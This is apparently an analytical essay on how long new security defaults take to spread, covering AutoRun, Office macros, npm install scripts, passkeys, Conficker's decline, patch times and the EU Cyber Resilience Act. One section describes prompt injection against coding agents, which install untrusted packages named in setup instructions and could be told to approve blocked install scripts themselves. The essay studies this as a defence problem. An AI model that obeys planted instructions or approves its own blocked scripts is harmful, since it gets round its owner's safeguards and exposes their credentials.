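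Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. Critics quoted by InfoQ would prefer maintainers to sign their packages with their own keys. One of them described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let him send code to roughly 70,000 companies. An attacker who steals an account can't sign packages with the maintainer's key if it is stored elsewhere. But a project gains little from signing if it keeps the key on its build machine because, as another commenter replied, an attacker who controls that machine can have it sign malware too.

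### A password, a program or a payment

Many of these attacks start when someone deceives a maintainer or an employee. How much a design change can help depends on what the attacker asks the victim for.

Replacing passwords with passkeys can protect people who are fooled by a fake login page, because a passkey won't work there. Microsoft made passkeys the default for users of Entra, its login service for organisations, from 1 September 2026. It will retire its own text and voice codes on 1 February 2027, according to Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default*. Organisations that still want those codes can buy them from another company, so this fallback will become less common but not disappear.

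Permission to run a program is harder to refuse. A company can let employees run only approved software, and most office workers would seldom notice. But programmers and people at home need to install new things, and the steps on a ClickFix page can also appear in genuine instructions. The most useful changes, like those in npm 12, remove cases where code runs that no one decided to run, but users still have to judge whether the code they choose to run is safe.

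Payments are the hardest case, because people routinely send money to new accounts. A bank or accounting system can check that a person has the authority to make a payment, but not whether the reason given for it is true. A company can require a second person's approval for large transfers, or a call to a phone number already on file. Both rules make the scam harder, and a delay may leave time to cancel the transfer, but the rules work only if people follow them when a caller says the matter is urgent.

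### AI agents that obey what they read

An AI agent that writes code or handles email can be tricked too. It often has its owner's logins and permission to run programs, and it reads text from strangers as part of its work. If that text contains instructions, the agent may follow them. The problem resembles SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries, because they process instructions and data as the same kind of text.

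*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrusted package source. Most of the agents installed the packages without objecting. The most cautious model refused when the source was an outside website, but when the source appeared to be on the same computer, it raised the problem only after it had installed the package and the package's install script had run.

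npm 12 would block that script by default. However, an agent that can type any command can also approve the script, and the same setup instructions could tell it to. The approval has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

GitHub faced a similar problem with simpler software. Many projects use automated jobs that start when a stranger proposes a change, and some of these jobs ran the stranger's code with access to the project's credentials. According to GitHub's account of its 2026 reforms, the tool that fetches code for these jobs no longer fetches a stranger's code in the situations attackers exploited most, unless the project allows it. Less trusted jobs also can't change stored files that more privileged jobs will use later.

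The same principle would suit AI agents. An agent that reads strangers' text could run on a separate machine with no saved logins. If it needs access to something, it could get a credential that covers one task and expires soon after. A firewall could limit which sites the agent contacts, so that if it finds a secret, it can't send it to the attacker. GitHub is testing a firewall for its automated jobs, but so far it only records where they connect. These limits would hold even if training failed to stop the attacker's text from deceiving the model.

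The drawback is that the agent can do less. People want an assistant that reads their email and acts on it, which gives real authority to a program that reads text from strangers. The owner could approve each action, but someone who gets fifty requests a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, as people did with Office's "Enable Content" button. It would be better to ask only about the few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package or sending money. For example, an agent that sorts invoices has to read what strangers send, but it can prepare payments without being able to make them.

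## How long did past changes take, and how soon could the next ones come?

Many of the protections just described already exist, but somebody has to switch them on for everyone. In the earlier waves, that step could take years.

### From first abuse to default

In this table, a remedy is available once people can get it by choosing it.

| Wave | First large abuse | Remedy available | Remedy made default | Visible fall |
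|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network worms | 2001 (Code Red) | 2001 (Windows XP firewall) | August 2004 | From mid-2004, before the default |
| USB worms | Late 2008 | August or November 2009 | February 2011 | By May 2011 |
| Excel 4.0 macros | Between 2018 and 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 | October 2021 to June 2022 |
| VBA macros | 1995, and again in 2014 | March 2016 | July 2022 to January 2023 | 2022, almost complete by early 2023 |
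| Exploit kits | By 2012 | No single date | September 2014 (Java), late 2016 (Flash) | First half of 2016 |
| Credential stuffing | By 2018 | By 2018 (second factors) | From October 2023, on some accounts | Not yet |

AutoRun is the clearest case of a long wait and a quick result. XP and Vista owners had to download the update themselves for 15 to 18 months before Microsoft delivered it automatically. The range reflects a disagreement over when the optional download appeared, which Microsoft's blog archive dates to August 2009 and Shostack dates to November. Infections fell within about three months of automatic delivery. The VBA block came after a wait of more than six years. The last macro campaigns had nearly vanished about six months after the block began to reach ordinary users, although most of the decline came earlier.

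The other cases fit less well. Network worms and exploit kits declined before the main defaults were introduced, and Excel 4.0 macros took longer to decline than Microsoft took to restrict them. The table also leaves out remedies that never became the default, so it probably understates the usual wait.

The Register reported 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after the AutoRun update than in the three months before. If the update would have prevented as many in every quarter of the wait, the delay allowed 6.5 to 7.8 million infections. This estimate is rough because Microsoft's tools may have counted some computers more than once and missed others.

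Some recent default protections came sooner. GitHub turned off npm install scripts by default ten months after the first Shai-Hulud worm, and Apple added its Terminal alert about 16 months after ClickFix surged.

### Why defaults come late

A change is quickest when one company can make it alone, as Microsoft could with AutoRun because it owned Windows. Moving away from passwords is slower because thousands of separate sites each decide whether to accept them.

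Even a company with that control may hesitate to change a product that people already have. Within a week of Blaster's appearance, Microsoft said it would ship new copies of XP with the firewall fully on, according to Bekker's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*. Its server version of Windows already came that way. Russ Cooper, a frequent critic of the company, said Microsoft had never before changed an existing product's defaults. People who already had XP waited another year for the change, which came in Service Pack 2.

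A new default can break legitimate uses, which is the main reason to hesitate. When Microsoft announced the AutoRun change in April 2009, it described the decision as a new balance between security and usability. Shostack wouldn't call AutoRun a vulnerability, because the feature worked as designed, and Microsoft labelled the update "non-security". Microsoft's partners had objected to the change, and the company told The Register that it had waited until the industry agreed. Some partners used the delay to build USB sticks that kept the old behaviour by other means.

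That delay may have had some benefit. Microsoft had to withdraw the VBA block for three weeks after customers complained, and an AutoRun update forced on everyone in 2009 might have been withdrawn too. But partners had already had several months' notice when the optional download came out, and they seem unlikely to have needed another 15 months. GitHub had an easier decision with npm, since few packages declare install scripts.

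Software makers also have a weak incentive to change defaults. A company that changes one has to deal with the support calls and angry partners, while its customers pay for most of the infections that the change would prevent. Outside pressure can strengthen that incentive, and Healey credits companies and policymakers with pushing Microsoft into its security overhaul after the great worms.

Finally, a new default does little for people who never receive it, such as Windows XP users on Service Pack 2. It also does little while attackers can still use the old method, as they could with British chip cards that kept their magnetic stripes.

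### Conficker, six years later

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) provides the longest record of how old infections disappear. Computers infected with Conficker looked for instructions every day at a new list of web addresses. Defenders worked out the lists in advance, took control of the addresses and recorded which computers made contact. The attackers lost control of most of the infected machines and abandoned them, so the later decline in infections mainly reflects computers being cleaned or replaced.

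The records run from February 2009 to September 2014, and the study covers 62 countries. Asghari and colleagues counted the internet addresses that made contact in an average hour. Over a longer period, they would have counted many German computers more than once, because those computers' addresses typically changed every 24 hours.

Microsoft had published the patch before the worm appeared, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. The number of infected computers typically peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. From then on it followed

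infected machines after t weeks = H·e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak and γ the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a γ of 0.009, which means a fall of 37 per cent a year. In slow countries the fall was 23 per cent a year, and in the fastest it was more than 50 per cent. Six years after the defenders took over the addresses, nearly a million machines were still infected.

Asghari and colleagues think infections peaked because the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. They don't discuss the AutoRun update, which reached XP and Vista in February 2011, within weeks of the typical peak. Infections peaked earlier in some countries, so the update can't explain every peak, but it may have contributed to the decline by preventing reinfection from USB sticks.

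Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify and assist infected customers. Conficker infections declined no faster in these countries than in the others (p = 0.54), though there were so few of these countries that the test could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its owners could no longer use it. That would have been a mistake, because about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6 per cent when the researchers compared addresses day by day.

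Software piracy mattered much more. Peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, after allowing for technological development and the share of computers running XP or Vista. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared losing access. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

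In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista. Owners of infected computers were evidently less likely than other owners to replace their machines, so average replacement rates understate the remaining risk.

### Forty-three days to patch

Companies have staff to install updates, but they are slow too. In Verizon's 2026 data on more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The flaws came from CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so they should have been the most urgent.

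Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 per cent. The 43-day figure must leave out many flaws that weren't fully fixed, because a median over all of them would require at least half to be fixed. Healey's 243-day figure is an average and measures something different, so the two figures don't show a trend.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that in nearly every product category, more than half the affected machines remained unpatched. Tenable sells software for managing unpatched machines, but it supplied data for Verizon's report.

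The time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, according to Healey. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch a flaw is exposed for almost all of that time if attackers target it. It also has to repeat the work for each new flaw, whereas a new default has to reach a machine only once. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025.

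### How long old devices last

Some devices never receive updates, so a new default reaches their owners only when they buy a replacement. Suppose they replace 15 per cent of the remaining old devices each year. Then the share left after t years is 0.85^t, and half are gone after

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3 years

The same calculation with other rates gives a sense of the range.

| Share of remaining machines that disappears each year | Half gone | 90 per cent gone | 95 per cent gone |
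|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (fast Conficker countries) | 1 year | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 37 per cent (median Conficker country) | 1.5 years | 5 years | 6.5 years |
| 23 per cent (slow Conficker countries) | 2.7 years | 8.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 15 per cent (hypothetical long-lived devices) | 4.3 years | 14.2 years | 18.4 years |

The last column matters because, in the worked example, AI lowered the cost of attacks, which raised the share of machines that a default must reach from half to 95 per cent. If 15 per cent of the remaining old machines are replaced each year, reaching half takes 4.3 years and reaching 95 per cent takes more than 18.

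A constant rate is a simplification. The last old devices probably belong to people who, like Conficker's victims, are the least inclined to replace them, so replacing them may take longer than this rate implies. It could take less time if a manufacturer switched off a service that the devices need.

### Could AI speed up the defenders?

AI can speed up writing and checking the code for a design change. But it would have saved little time on AutoRun or VBA macros, because Microsoft had finished the code long before it changed the defaults. The delay came from partners, customers and old machines.

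AI might still help with those if it could find out in advance what a change would break, such as which employees still need macros. I know of no measurement of how much time this saves.

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that flaws are already being found faster than they are fixed, and that the backlog has forced some programmes that receive reports of flaws to close. Verizon's patch times can't show whether AI will change this, because they come from 2025, before the strongest models arrived.

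A better test began at the start of December 2026, when eight American technology companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers, "as soon as possible". Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that the agency had warned about undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, though it saw no immediate and widespread threat. The eight include Apple, Google and Microsoft, which control much of the world's software, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best AI. If these companies can't get ordinary organisations to switch quickly, lack of programming effort is probably not the main obstacle.

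### Can laws and buyers move defaults?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products must have a secure default configuration, unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a made-to-order product. Where applicable, products must also install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

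This puts some of the cost of a bad default on the company that chose it, though a fine doesn't compensate the victims. The Act might also have shortened the argument over AutoRun, because its definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit (European Union, 2024). AutoRun would probably have met that definition even though it worked as designed.

However, the Act doesn't specify which settings are secure. Manufacturers have to judge the risks of their own products, and for most products they can also assess their own compliance. Technical standards will give more detail, but they are arriving late. The first were due by September 2026, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, but the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the first publication date as 18 November. More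 are due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the rules take full effect.

Old products are a larger gap. Under the European Union's *Article 69 Transitional provisions* (2024), products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Manufacturers must already report attacks on flaws in these products, and send a first warning within 24 hours, but reporting a flaw doesn't remove it. If owners replace 15 per cent of the remaining exempt devices each year, half will still be in use in early 2032 and a tenth in early 2042.

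Security updates for new products will also end eventually, though manufacturers must generally provide them for at least five years. In its guidance, the Commission expects longer support for products that last longer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. With only five years of updates, a factory controller that runs for 20 years could spend 15 of them without any.

The Act also doesn't cover ordinary websites that aren't part of a product, so it can't require an online shop to stop accepting passwords. It exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is responsible for that product.

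Any public or private organisation can set stricter conditions for what it buys than the Act does, although EU countries generally can't set stricter rules for selling the products the Act covers. A government could, for example, refuse to buy a login system that keeps passwords as a fallback. Large customers helped to change Microsoft after the worms. People buying home routers have much less influence, and few can tell a safe router from an unsafe one. The Act is meant to help them by making it easier to see how long a product will be supported.

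### How soon the next changes could come

The estimates below are inferences from past cases and do not appear in any of the sources. They are for when most of the protection would take effect, not when it would first be released.

| Change | Closest precedent | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A default that one vendor can deliver to existing users, such as npm's block on install scripts | AutoRun: about three months after automatic delivery | 3 to 12 months after delivery begins |
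| Logins that no longer accept a password alone | British chip cards: seven years from wide introduction to the collapse of counterfeit fraud | 2028 to 2032 on large services, later elsewhere |
| Safer languages for new code | Android: memory-safety flaws down by 84 per cent in five years | About five years after a project switches |
| Safer industrial, medical and other embedded devices | Replacement at 15 per cent a year | 10 to 20 years |

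The first estimate excludes the time a vendor takes to decide, which was the longest part of the AutoRun case. The login estimate assumes the largest providers will soon begin removing passwords from old accounts as well as new ones. Such changes can be late even when only one company is involved. Microsoft started shutting off old login methods in its own email service two years later than planned.

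Owners of embedded devices can't wait 10 to 20 years for replacements. They will need measures that don't depend on updating the device, such as keeping it off the internet or strictly limiting what can connect to it.

### The pace of the attackers' models

AI's ability to attack is growing faster than any of these changes happened, except the first. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, replacing a figure of eight months from three months earlier. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months. If the 4.7-month rate continued, tasks would become 9 to 14 times as long during a delay as long as AutoRun's. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded it.

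For crime, it may matter more when such abilities reach open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats their lag of four to seven months behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare. The AutoRun change was optional for at least twice that long. Open models were also cheaper to use. One long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

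The gap may be wider for writing exploits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American assessment from July 2026 in which a leading open-weight model achieved full code execution on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. The paper still describes the overall gap as narrowing. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview.

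Defenders may have longer than these comparisons suggest, because criminals don't use every method as soon as it becomes possible. They took nearly four years to exploit the easier macro prompt in Office 2010. But a defence that relies on friction could be out of date before it reaches most machines. A change that will take ten years to spread should therefore be a hard barrier, such as a passkey that fully replaces the password, because attackers with better models would still have no password to guess.

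### What would prove the estimates wrong

The estimate for single-vendor defaults is too short if most npm worms in late 2027 still run at install time on machines that should have been updated. If infections barely fall because attackers have moved their code elsewhere in the package, the default could still have spread as fast as estimated, but it would have done little to stop the worms.

The estimate for logins is too long if Google or Microsoft removes passwords from hundreds of millions of existing accounts during 2027 without locking out many of their owners. It is too short if most large services still let people log in with only a password in 2032.

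The five-year estimate for code is too pessimistic if, by 2028, a company ships a major browser or operating system in which AI has replaced most of the old C and C++. A few more translated libraries the size of giflib wouldn't be enough to show that.

The estimate for embedded devices depends mostly on the replacement rate, which manufacturers could measure by counting how many old devices still contact their servers. If that number falls by 37 per cent a year, as Conficker infections did in the median country, 90 per cent of the old devices will be gone in five years rather than 14.
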